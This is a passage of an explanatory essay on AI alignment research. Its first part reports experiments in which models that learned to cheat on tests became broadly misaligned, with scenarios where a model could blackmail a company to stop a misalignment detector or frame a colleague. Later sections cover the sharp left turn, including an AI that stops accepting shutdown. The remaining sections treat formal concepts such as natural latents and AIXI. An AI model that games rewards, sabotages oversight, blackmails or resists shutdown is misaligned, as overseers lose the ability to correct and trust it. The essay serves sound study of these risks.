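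Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. The tests also covered situations far removed from coding. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from deploying a system that would detect misalignment. In another, it could frame a colleague for a compliance violation to expand its own role.

The result changed when the training prompt described cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to. Apparently the model generalised from what cheating meant in that context, rather than from the cheating itself. This matches the security-course result, although Jose and Stastny note that another replication, on different models, found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

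The researchers then tried to change the model's concept of cheating before reinforcement learning began, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model passed every check they made. It expressed the new view, applied it to related situations and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat without a reassuring prompt, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The documents alone had made the model somewhat worse on the blackmail test, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out.

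This is the most worrying of these results for premise 3, because the model's concept of cheating passed a wide range of checks that did not show at all how it would respond to further training.

The measured sizes of these effects may be unreliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but much of the apparent improvement came from differences in answer length. This is a reason for caution about Wang and colleagues' finding that 200 harmless examples fully reversed the effect of insecure code. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can behave very differently. They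 also warn that lost ability can be scored as misalignment on common tests.

Cheating doesn't always have such broad effects either. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that hacked rewards on real coding tasks, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

The experiments give little evidence about whether people would notice such a failure in a superintelligence, because 44 ordinary questions exposed it here and the models made no serious effort to hide it. Some failures are harder to find. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which common remedies, including harmless fine-tuning and reassuring prompts, stopped the misbehaviour on general tests but not on prompts that resembled the original training data.

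### When the model of the world changes

In all of these experiments, people could still say what the right behaviour was. A change in a system's ontology, meaning the objects and states it uses to model the world, is harder to deal with. If the system's goal refers to those objects and the system then adopts a better model, somebody or something has to translate the goal into the terms of the new model.

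de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms at all. The old goal hasn't become false or harmful. It just doesn't assign a value to anything.

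One way out is to define the goal by the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, since those stay the same when the model changes. de Blanc rejects this because people care about the world outside the agent, and an agent that cares only about its inputs may tamper with them. He proposes a translation instead. Let U be the utility function over the old model's states, and let φ(s | t) be the probability that state t in the new model corresponds to state s in the old one. The new utility function is then

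U′(t) = Σ φ(s | t) × U(s), with the sum running over the old states s.

To find φ, he looks for the mapping that translates between the two models in both directions and makes their predictions about movements and observations match as closely as possible.

He tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at an end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The method matches the two ends exactly, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The new middle position has no counterpart, and the method splits it almost equally between the two old inner positions.

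That split didn't matter for de Blanc's goal, but it would for others. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left. His formula gives the new second position a utility of 1 and the new middle position a utility of about 0.5. The 0.5 comes from the structure of the two models, not from anyone's judgement that the middle is half as good, and people who cared about the second position might have had good reasons to choose 0 or 1 instead. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it can't handle large models.

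A fixed ontology can go badly wrong, as MIRI's *Ontology identification* shows with a hypothetical AI built to make diamond. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They let it consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, and they define diamond in terms of those atoms. When the AI sees evidence of nuclear physics, it can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows that. The simplest explanation left is that it is watching a simulation, run on a gigantic computer that is itself made of indivisible atoms. So it tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, and we can't predict what it would do in the real one.

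Letting the AI believe in nuclei wouldn't help if its utility function stayed the same. Suppose it is 99.9999% sure that atoms have parts. Its utility function counts only indivisible carbon atoms, so every outcome in that universe scores 0. If D(a) is the diamond it expects from action a in the remaining one-in-a-million case, then

EU(a) = 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × D(a).

The first term is the same for every action, so the AI bases all its decisions on a hypothesis it considers almost certainly false.

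The obvious repair, redefining carbon as any atom whose nucleus has six protons, leaves the AI to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, makes real diamond. Either answer fits the old definition and everything else the programmers said. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once people break "person" down into abilities such as empathy and language, they have to decide which abilities matter, which depends on their values rather than on facts about chimpanzees. The AI could ask its programmers, but the instruction to do so relies on a concept of "programmer" that a new model might also disrupt.

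Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, uses a more general term for these problems, model splintering, which he defines in episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022) as what happens when the features or concepts behind a goal break down. His example is the ether, the substance physicists once thought carried light. They gave it up without throwing out all the physics they had built on it. Everyday concepts can splinter without any new physics. *Reward splintering for AI design* treats happiness as a label for a bundle of features that usually occur together, including a sense of well-being, certain brain chemicals, genuine smiles and a tendency to say "I am happy". An AI that could produce the smiles without the well-being would have to know which of these features "happiness" was meant to refer to.

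Armstrong's example also gives some reason for optimism. People have changed their physics several times, and they still valued diamonds after physicists discovered the nucleus. They did this without a formula, perhaps because "diamond" was never tied to the lowest level of their model. A realistic AI would probably also work at several levels, thinking about wings when it designs an aeroplane and atoms when it does chemistry. The diamond AI goes wrong partly because its programmers wrote the goal directly in terms of basic particles. Still, *Ontology identification* predicts that an AI will face this problem long before it discovers new physics, as soon as it finds a more efficient way to represent the things it already knows about.

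### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks failures of this kind will arrive together with a leap in ability. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that at some point an AI system will begin to generalise far beyond its training, well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He expects that its alignment will not generalise along with its abilities, and he calls this moment the "sharp left turn".

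Soares's argument depends on a difference between abilities and goals. Very different tasks reward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking, so many kinds of training push a system towards the same abilities. But a system can use them to pursue almost any goal, and he sees no equally strong push towards the goals its developers intended. A system with nearly any goal also does better if nobody shuts it down, so as it becomes more capable, it has more reason to work around the restrictions its training put in place.

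Soares imagines a team that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the team concludes that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI can still use what it learned to judge situations accurately, but it no longer accepts being shut down. Soares therefore isn't reassured by models that give good moral answers, since a system can know what people want without wanting it.

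Like Wentworth, Soares draws on human evolution, pointing out that people didn't start to pursue reproductive fitness even once they could understand it. This is a single case, and he grants that developers can foresee problems and adjust their training, which natural selection couldn't do. Another difference is that our ancestors had no concept of reproductive fitness for evolution to attach a desire to, whereas language models have a detailed concept of what people want before anyone trains them to be helpful.

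*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, sets out the opposing claim that alignment generalises further than capabilities. One reason to believe this is that a model trained on a vast range of human writing has seen people apply ideas such as harm and honesty in many settings, including many where it couldn't act competently itself. Recognising a harmful plan is also often easier than carrying one out. And if different learners tend to converge on the same abstractions, as some researchers suspect, a more capable model should understand these ideas better. The review traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much supervision the AI will have, and its own conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

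The CoinRun result fits Soares's description on a small scale, since the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its goal didn't. However, its training gave it no way to tell the coin from the end of the level, and a few varied examples solved most of the problem. The agent also had no broad knowledge of human concepts, so the result isn't evidence against the opposing view.

The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence, and they support both sides. A model that connects bad car advice with bank robbery has a concept of bad character much like ours, and it applies that concept far outside the training data. This supports the claim that broadly trained models generalise human concepts well. It also suggests that goals can't vary as freely as Soares's argument implies, because good and bad behaviour each seem to be linked across very different tasks. If so, training a model to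 behave well in some areas could improve its behaviour in many others.

But a few thousand bad answers were enough to change which character the model acted out, presumably without removing its understanding of the good one. This resembles Soares's distinction between knowing what people want and wanting it. The synthetic documents support him more directly, because the model that gave all the right answers about cheating turned out worse after further training.

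None of these models went through anything like a sharp left turn, because the fine-tuning changed their behaviour without making them much more capable. A closer test would align a model, make it far more capable by training it on tasks that don't reward cheating, and then check whether the same concepts still guided what it did. Soares says he might change his mind if systems passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognise them when he sees them. He also admits that people who doubt his view now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late.

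## What a formal concept that holds would look like

Premise 5 depends on there being formal concepts that hold up. Wentworth calls such a concept a "true name", meaning a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended under heavy optimisation pressure. Many people suspect that there are no true names, because every measure is an imperfect proxy. *Why Agent Foundations?* responds with an example from electronic security.

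### A leaking signal

Engineers design a device that handles secrets and gives off a faint radio signal. They make sure this signal has zero correlation with the signals inside the device. An adversary still recovers the secrets by using fourth-order statistics, which pick up patterns that correlation misses.

A smaller example shows how this can happen. Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the leaked signal Y be X squared. Their covariance, which is zero whenever their correlation is zero, is

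E[XY] − E[X] × E[Y] = E[X³] − E[X] × E[X²] = 0.

But anyone who sees Y = 0 knows that X is 0, and anyone who sees Y = 1 knows that it isn't. An adversary who guesses X blindly will be right a third of the time, while one who sees Y first will be right two thirds of the time.

Mutual information measures everything that one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log2(P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))).

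Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. In the example, X = 0 contributes 0.528 bits and the other two cases contribute 0.195 bits each, for a total of 0.918 bits. The secret contains 1.585 bits, so the uncorrelated signal reveals more than half of it.

Correlation measures only linear relationships. Mutual information between X and Y is zero only if every function of X is uncorrelated with every function of Y. Wentworth's engineers should therefore have designed the device so that the leaked radio signal had zero mutual information with the signals inside. Then the adversary could learn nothing about the internal signals from the leak, however hard they tried.

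### Why no decoder can succeed

Let Z be whatever the adversary's decoder produces from Y. The decoder can be any program, with unlimited computing power and its own source of random numbers, as long as Y is its only information about X. There are two ways to add up what Y and Z together reveal about X:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

Here I(X; Z | Y) is the information Z gives about X to someone who already has Y. It is zero because the decoder had only Y. The last term can't be negative, so I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), which is the data-processing inequality. If the signal carries no information about the secret, nothing computed from the signal does either.

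The one-time pad is a real example. The sender has a key with as many bits as the message, and flips each message bit where the key has a 1. If the key bits are fair coin tosses, each encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the message bit was. For a message of n bits, every possible ciphertext has probability 1/2ⁿ under every possible message, so the mutual information between message and ciphertext is exactly zero. An eavesdropper who tried every key would recover every possible message of that length, with no way to tell which one was real. Claude Shannon published a proof of the pad's security in 1949.

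The proof requires a key that is random, secret and never reused. If a sender uses the same key twice, an eavesdropper can combine the two ciphertexts to cancel the key, leaving only a mixture of the two messages. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read part of the traffic. This didn't refute the theorem, because reusing the pads violated one of its conditions.

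Zero mutual information is a better definition of secrecy than zero correlation because it holds against every possible decoder, including those nobody has invented, and because its guarantee comes with explicit assumptions that people can check. Researchers in agent foundations would like to define goals and the acceptance of correction in the same way, so that no plan can exploit the definition while its stated assumptions hold.

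### Nearly zero

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample. If two people each toss a fair coin three times and both get heads, heads, tails, the mutual information estimated from the sample is 0.918 bits, although the true value is zero. The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence. The commenter added that in a physical device the true value is never exactly zero.

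Still, a small leak can help the adversary only a little. Pinsker's inequality implies that seeing Y can raise the chance of a correct guess by at most √(I/2), where I is the mutual information in nats. If a device leaks a millionth of a bit about a secret coin toss, the adversary's chance of guessing it rises from 50% to at most 50.06%. Leaks can add up, so the limit has to apply to everything the adversary collects. After 10,000 such leaks with independent noise, the total could reach 0.01 bits and the limit would be about 56%.

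The definition therefore tolerates approximation, much as optimising a proxy that is never off by more than e gives a result at most 2e worse than the best available. But someone still has to show that the leak is small, and the commenter argued that samples from a black box can't show this either. Wentworth compares the difficulty to deciding whether a program will ever stop. No method works for every program, but programmers can still write software that avoids infinite loops. Similarly, engineers who understand their device can add enough shielding to keep the leak below a chosen limit. This is a good answer for a circuit that people designed, but it is less reassuring for a neural network, whose parts nobody designed and few people understand.

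### Channels nobody modelled

The device might also leak through its vibrations or its power consumption, and a proof about radio signals doesn't cover those. Engineers need to measure what all the channels reveal together, because testing each one separately can miss a leak. With a one-time pad, for example, neither the ciphertext nor the key alone reveals anything about the message, but together they reveal all of it. If the radio signal leaked the ciphertext and the power consumption leaked the key, engineers who tested one channel at a time would find zero mutual information with the message in both tests.

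The evolved circuit that turned its own board into a radio exploited a gap of this kind, and no theorem can close every such gap in advance. But a proof still rules out every attack through the channels it covers. If secrets leak anyway, the engineers know that one of their assumptions is false and can look for it. They can also use the definition to check each change, for example by asking whether speeding up a circuit that adds numbers has made its timing depend on those numbers.

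This falls far short of safety against unlimited optimisation, since a capable enough adversary would attack the assumptions. Some defenders of Wentworth's approach accept this. They want to build a system that is on people's side, rather than contain a hostile superintelligence. Such a system would use its own abilities to keep the plan on course instead of exploiting every small flaw.

### Recognising a true name

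Scott Garrabrant, who with Manheim sorted Goodhart failures into four kinds, thinks Wentworth's definition describes a consequence of having a true name but doesn't say what a true name is. Similarly, "it is robust to people trying to push it" describes something with inertia without defining inertia. Wentworth largely agrees, although he thinks robustness to optimisation might be enough for a concept to count as a true name.

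Researchers have no definition of a formal concept that holds, so they need another way to recognise one. Wentworth's test is to show, by both proof and experiment, that systems which meet the formal conditions also have the other properties people expect of the concept. Mutual information does well on this test. Its formula has no term for a decoder, yet it implies the data-processing inequality, under which no decoder can increase the information a signal carries about its source.

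In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth adds that researchers may have to find several concepts at once. Newton could tell that he had the right notions of force, mass and acceleration because a simple equation connected them. A poor definition tends to produce theorems that assume a lot and prove little. Wentworth's example is modularity, the degree to which a system consists of separate parts. Researchers measure it in neural networks with formulas from graph theory, which he considers good enough to spot a very modular network but too crude to support strong theorems.

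Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* (2018) sets out a related standard for whole AI designs. A design is robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on the system staying weak. One way to check this is to imagine that the system actually maximises whatever it is optimising for. A design is robust to scaling down if its safety doesn't depend on the system being very capable. For instance, a plan that relies on an AI to notice its designers' mistakes could be dangerous if the AI can pursue a flawed goal before it can recognise the flaw. A design is robust to relative scale if its safety doesn't depend on parts of the system, such as a planner and the overseer that checks its plans, being about equally capable.

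The one-time pad is robust to scaling up because its security proof holds however much computing power the attacker has. Most internet encryption lacks this robustness because it relies on certain calculations taking too long. Wentworth's definition of a true name mainly concerns scaling up, so a concept could meet it and still cause problems when a weak system applies it badly, or when one part of a system becomes much more capable than another.

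### Crabs, ghosts and nails

Another commenter doubted that every useful concept has a true name, and asked what the true name of a crab or a ghost would be. Crab-like bodies have evolved several times from different ancestors, so "crab" could mean a branch of the evolutionary tree or a body shape, and we can't use mathematics to find out which one people care about. "Ghost" doesn't correspond to anything in the world. The concept of human values could be ambiguous in the way "crab" is, or it could fail to correspond to anything, as "ghost" does.

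Wentworth suggests that researchers might not need a true name for values if they can find one for a "pointer" to values, a process that produces the right answer without anyone writing it down. In his example, the nail problem was solved without anyone having to define a good nail, because competitive markets and sellers' reputations led factories to make nails people wanted.

A commenter replied that this works only within limits. Wentworth agrees but says that the formal theory of markets identifies those limits. For example, the process breaks down if a factory owner is clever enough to get around the market. Another reply, which is harder to answer, is that people's preferences conflict, change and respond to manipulation, so choosing a process for interpreting them is itself a question of values. For example, an AI that is supposed to do whatever a person will later approve of has a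 reason to brainwash that person.

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth separates mathematical abstractions, such as information, from physical ones, such as water bottles or sunglasses. He expects the physical ones to be harder to define, because that may also require a lot of data about this particular world. He counts agency among the mathematical ones, although he admits that researchers don't yet have the language for it.

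### Looking for what many instances share

Wentworth thinks true names should in one sense be easy to find, since they turn up everywhere. A researcher could study many instances of a concept and extract the same formulation from any of them. But this works only if the instances share a structure that exists in the world and not just in the researcher's way of looking at them.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that such structure exists. In Wentworth's account on AXRP, many kinds of mind that develop in the same world will converge on roughly the same abstractions, people mostly use those abstractions, and the abstractions consist mostly of information that matters far from where it originated.

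He has proved what he calls the telephone theorem, which is related to the third part. It concerns a series of shells around a small piece of the world, where the piece can affect things outside only through each shell in turn. By the data-processing inequality, each shell carries no more information about the centre than the one before it. Over a long distance, noise wipes out all of this information except what the shells pass on almost perfectly.

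### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when two minds with different internal models must share a concept. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about a series of numbers. Alice thinks of the numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them with a big neural network. The bias is a latent variable in Alice's model, meaning that she uses it to explain the numbers but never observes it directly. She wants to know whether anything in Bob's network must correspond to the bias.

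Let X1 be the first 500 rolls, X2 the next 500 and Λ the bias. A natural latent meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so P(x1, x2 | λ) = P(x1 | λ) × P(x2 | λ). To someone who knows the bias, the first 500 rolls reveal nothing about the next 500.
- Redundancy: each set of observations is enough to determine Λ, so H(Λ | X1) = 0 and H(Λ | X2) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Either set of 500 rolls gives about the same estimate of the bias.

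The bias meets the second condition only approximately, which is typical of realistic cases.

Now let M be whatever latent variable Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell assume only that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X1 and X2, and that each one's latent satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent also satisfies redundancy, then

H(Λ | M) = I(Λ; Λ | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) = 0.

The first step holds because a variable's information about itself equals its uncertainty. The second follows from the data-processing inequality again, since Λ can be calculated from either X1 or X2 alone. The last follows from mediation for Bob's latent. So Bob's latent determines Alice's, however strange his model is.

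Conversely, only natural latents give Alice a guarantee that covers every latent Bob could choose. Bob could use X1 or X2 itself as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to cover both choices, Alice's latent must follow from X1 alone and from X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition. Like zero mutual information, the guarantee covers every possibility within a stated class, in this case every model that Bob might use.

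Small errors in the conditions cause only small errors in the translation. In one worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most of the flips were heads, and then repeats the experiment. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that same result.

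Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose two sensors each report 0 or 1 equally often and agree 90% of the time. Their readings share 0.531 bits of information, but every combination of readings can occur, so neither reading determines the other. The only variable that can be computed exactly from each reading alone is a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the sensors tend to agree.

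A natural latent can also stop being one. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Every sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common. But if someone heats one end of the container, the chunks no longer give the same temperature, and redundancy fails. The theorem protects a concept against changes in the model of the world, but not against changes in the world. An AI whose score depended on one thermometer could still heat that thermometer.

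This would help with part of the diamond-making AI's problem. If "diamond" were a natural latent, a new model based on nuclear physics would still determine how much diamond there was, provided it made the same predictions about the relevant observations and its own latents explained how those observations were related. It probably wouldn't settle whether carbon-14 counts as diamond if almost none of the observations involved carbon-14. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but people would still have to find it inside the AI.

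### A failed proof and its replacement

An older definition allows a natural latent to contain random noise. It requires only that, once one observation is known, the other adds no information about Λ. Researchers can test data for these noisy latents fairly easily, but the noise weakens the guarantee. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that, under the stricter definition, any two natural latents for the same observations carry approximately the same information.

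In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that wherever a noisy natural latent exists, a noise-free one exists with errors at most about nine times as large. They expected it to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward". Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step that nobody could repair. The translation theorem didn't depend on the proof, but losing the proof left less reason to think the stricter definition covered enough cases.

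Lorell published a replacement proof on 11 August 2026. He had used language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The new proof has a factor of 1,771 instead of nine. If a noisy latent's errors add up to 0.01 bits, the proof guarantees that a noise-free one exists with errors of at most 17.7 bits, which is more information than many variables contain. Contributors have since reported reducing the factor to 96, and numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is about 2. The computer check makes another hidden mistake in the proof very unlikely, but it can't show that natural latents are the right formal version of a concept.

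### Whether different learners converge

The theorem applies to any Alice and Bob who meet its conditions, but it doesn't show that real minds will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect many to do so because a natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how two observations are related. A system with limited capacity should therefore tend to find it.

They also cite evidence that convergence is already common. People understand each other's words, and babies learn new ones from a few examples. Wentworth points out that there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting million-bit images into apples and everything else. A baby choosing among them by elimination would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled images, so it must already have a good idea of which groupings are likely to have names.

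Researchers have found many interpretable features inside neural networks. Engineers can merge networks or graft part of one onto another, and the result often works. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) reports signs that different modern networks represent the world in similar ways.

Much of this evidence has other explanations. Babies have human brains, so their shared concepts might reflect human biology more than the structure of the world. Language models learn from human writing, which would give them human concepts even if those concepts weren't natural. The networks that engineers merge are often fine-tuned versions of the same original model. A stronger test would compare systems with different designs, trained on different, non-human data.

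There is also evidence against convergence. Changes to an image that are too small for people to see can make a neural network misclassify it, so its concept of a panda can't be quite the same as ours. A critic of the hypothesis also points out that nobody in 1600 had a correct formal concept of pressure, temperature or entropy, although people then were as intelligent as people now. If these are natural abstractions, general intelligence doesn't guarantee that a mind will use them. But people in 1600 could tell hot from cold, so they may have had a rough concept of temperature without the mathematics.

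Wentworth concedes that good performance alone doesn't force systems to share concepts. A system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs and behave perfectly while its internal states looked like noise. He thinks training favours natural abstractions because it tends to select solutions that still work after small changes to the data or to the network's parameters. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentions a finding that fits this idea. Neural networks can memorise random images with random labels, but this takes them longer than learning from real images.

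## Testing formal definitions of an agent

Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of an agent, and how plausible premise 5 is depends on how well they hold up. Some describe an ideal agent, one that makes the best possible use of everything it has observed. Others are tests of whether, or how strongly, an existing system such as a trained network pursues a goal.

### AIXI

The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, it sends an action to its environment and gets back a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. At the start, it assumes only that some computer program could be producing the percepts.

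AIXI chooses each action as follows.

1. It considers every computable environment ν, meaning every program that takes in actions and produces percepts, perhaps with an element of chance.
2. It gives each environment a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for most.
3. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the environment gave to the percepts so far, which eliminates environments that have made false predictions.
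4. It uses the weighted mixture to work out the expected reward of every plan, including plans that respond to later percepts, and takes the first action of the best one.

Written as a formula, the mixture is

ξ(e | a) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e | a),

where ν(e | a) is the probability that environment ν produces percepts e in response to actions a.

Suppose AIXI has two levers and only two environments to consider. In the first, which takes 10 bits to describe, the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. In the second, which takes 12 bits, the rewards are swapped. The weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI expects a reward of 0.8 from the left lever and 0.2 from the right, and pulls the left. If it gets no reward, it rules out the first environment and pulls the right lever from then on.

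AIXI is essentially the program in MIRI's diamond example that can maximise a score it receives from outside but not the amount of diamond in the world. Nobody could build it. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can even settle on AIXI's exact choices in the limit, although one can do so for a version that is almost as good. Researchers use AIXI as a standard of perfect intelligence, so it matters whether it really is perfect.

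### A bad choice of language

The length of a program depends on the programming language or, formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice of machine hardly matters for pure prediction. If a predictor with these weights guesses a computable series of bits, switching machines changes the upper bound on its total number of mistakes by only a constant.

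Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that nothing similar holds for AIXI. For any computable rule for choosing actions, they construct an environment that behaves just like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. They then choose a universal machine on which this environment has a short program, and call the resulting weights the dogmatic prior.

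Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the environment that enforces the rule has about 99% of the weight. AIXI then expects an average reward of less than 0.01 from deviating, because it is almost certain that deviating means zero reward forever. It will therefore follow the rule as long as it expects the rule to earn more than 0.01. It never discovers that deviating would go unpunished, because the two environments predict the same percepts until it deviates. If the rule predicts only every third bit of a series correctly, AIXI will also get only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get about half.

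This still satisfies the definition of AIXI, because every computable environment has some weight. By one standard, the bad machine isn't very unusual, since it needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written for the original machine. Leike and Hutter suggest that it should count as unnatural, but they know of no accepted definition of a natural machine.

The result also undermines an earlier claim for AIXI. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that every rule has this property, including a rule to do nothing. A rival that does better in some environment must at some point act differently from the original rule, and some computable environment rewards the original rule's action at that point and punishes the rival's.

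AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct its initial assumptions. Adding exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts on it for a while. But an agent that explores enough to do well in the long run, whichever universal machine sets its initial assumptions, may have to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter conclude that the right standard of optimality for a general agent is an open question.

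AIXI is therefore a reason to be cautious about premise 5. It had an exact definition and proofs of optimality, but one proof established almost nothing, and another depended on a choice that seemed like a technical detail.

### Putting the agent inside its world

AIXI is also separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite how it chooses actions. When it plans, it assumes that it will still pick the best action at every later step.

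A robot running an approximation of AIXI could have a drill that reaches its own processor. The robot can consider environments in which drilling leads to zero reward, or in which its outputs have no effect afterwards, but it can't represent the possibility that drilling would make it choose differently. It also has no special reason to expect drilling to cause harm before the first accident, because none of its hypotheses identifies the processor as what does its planning.

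*Embedded Agency* illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his head, and he affects it only through the controller. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She has no fixed boundary through which all information passes, she can modify herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. AIXI is a good model of Alexei, but a real AI system is in Emmy's position.

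The most direct repair is to let AIXI treat its own actions as part of the sequence it is trying to predict. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, even in perhaps the simplest possible environment, where the reward is always a copy of the action, there are sequences of actions for which the modified agent never reliably learns this rule. A technical correction to its probabilities solves the problem in every deterministic environment. They don't know how much the failure matters in practice, because the agent might never choose the actions that cause it.

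Wyeth and Hutter view reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers developed, more favourably. Unlike AIXI, it can model a world that contains agents as powerful as itself, using a mathematical device called a reflective oracle. This means it can also predict its own behaviour. It still assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how it would handle self-improvement.

### Trusting a successor

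An agent that can improve itself, or build a more capable replacement, needs some reason to trust the result. *Embedded Agency* lists the Löbian obstacle among the difficulties in establishing that trust.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, using a mathematical theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will face situations that the agent can't foresee. So it looks for a general guarantee that, for every action a,

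if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.

Suppose an agent relies on a formal theory T for its decisions and can prove in T, for every action, that if T proves the action is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, if T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then T can prove φ itself. The agent could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

To see why the theorem holds, write □φ for "T proves φ" and suppose T proves □φ → φ. A standard method for building self-referential sentences gives a sentence ψ equivalent to □ψ → φ.

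1. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves ψ, it can also verify that proof, so it proves □ψ. Together with step 1, this means that it proves φ.
3. T can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. Since T also proves □φ → φ, it proves □ψ → φ. But this is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
5. By step 2, T proves φ.

The agent could instead build a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T1 be T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent that reasons with T5 can trust a successor that reasons with T4, which can trust one that reasons with T3. The sequence ends at T0 after five generations, and each generation has weaker mathematics than the one before, even though it is meant to be an improvement.

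The obstacle applies to agents that insist on proof. People trust colleagues and their own future judgement without it, and current AI systems don't act on proofs of safety either. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility of safe self-improvement, but it shows that proof in a fixed theory is the wrong kind of trust to formalise. It is useful to learn this before anyone builds a system that relies on such proofs.

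### Logical induction

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found a partial answer called logical induction. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements instead of requiring proofs. Ordinary probability theory does not allow such uncertainty, because it requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows, however long the calculation would take.

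Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day a theorem prover adds to the list of proven statements, and traders buy and sell shares. A trader is any program whose trades vary smoothly with the prices and can be computed efficiently, meaning that the time needed on day n grows no faster than some power of n.

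On any day, several outcomes are still compatible with what the theorem prover has shown. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it.

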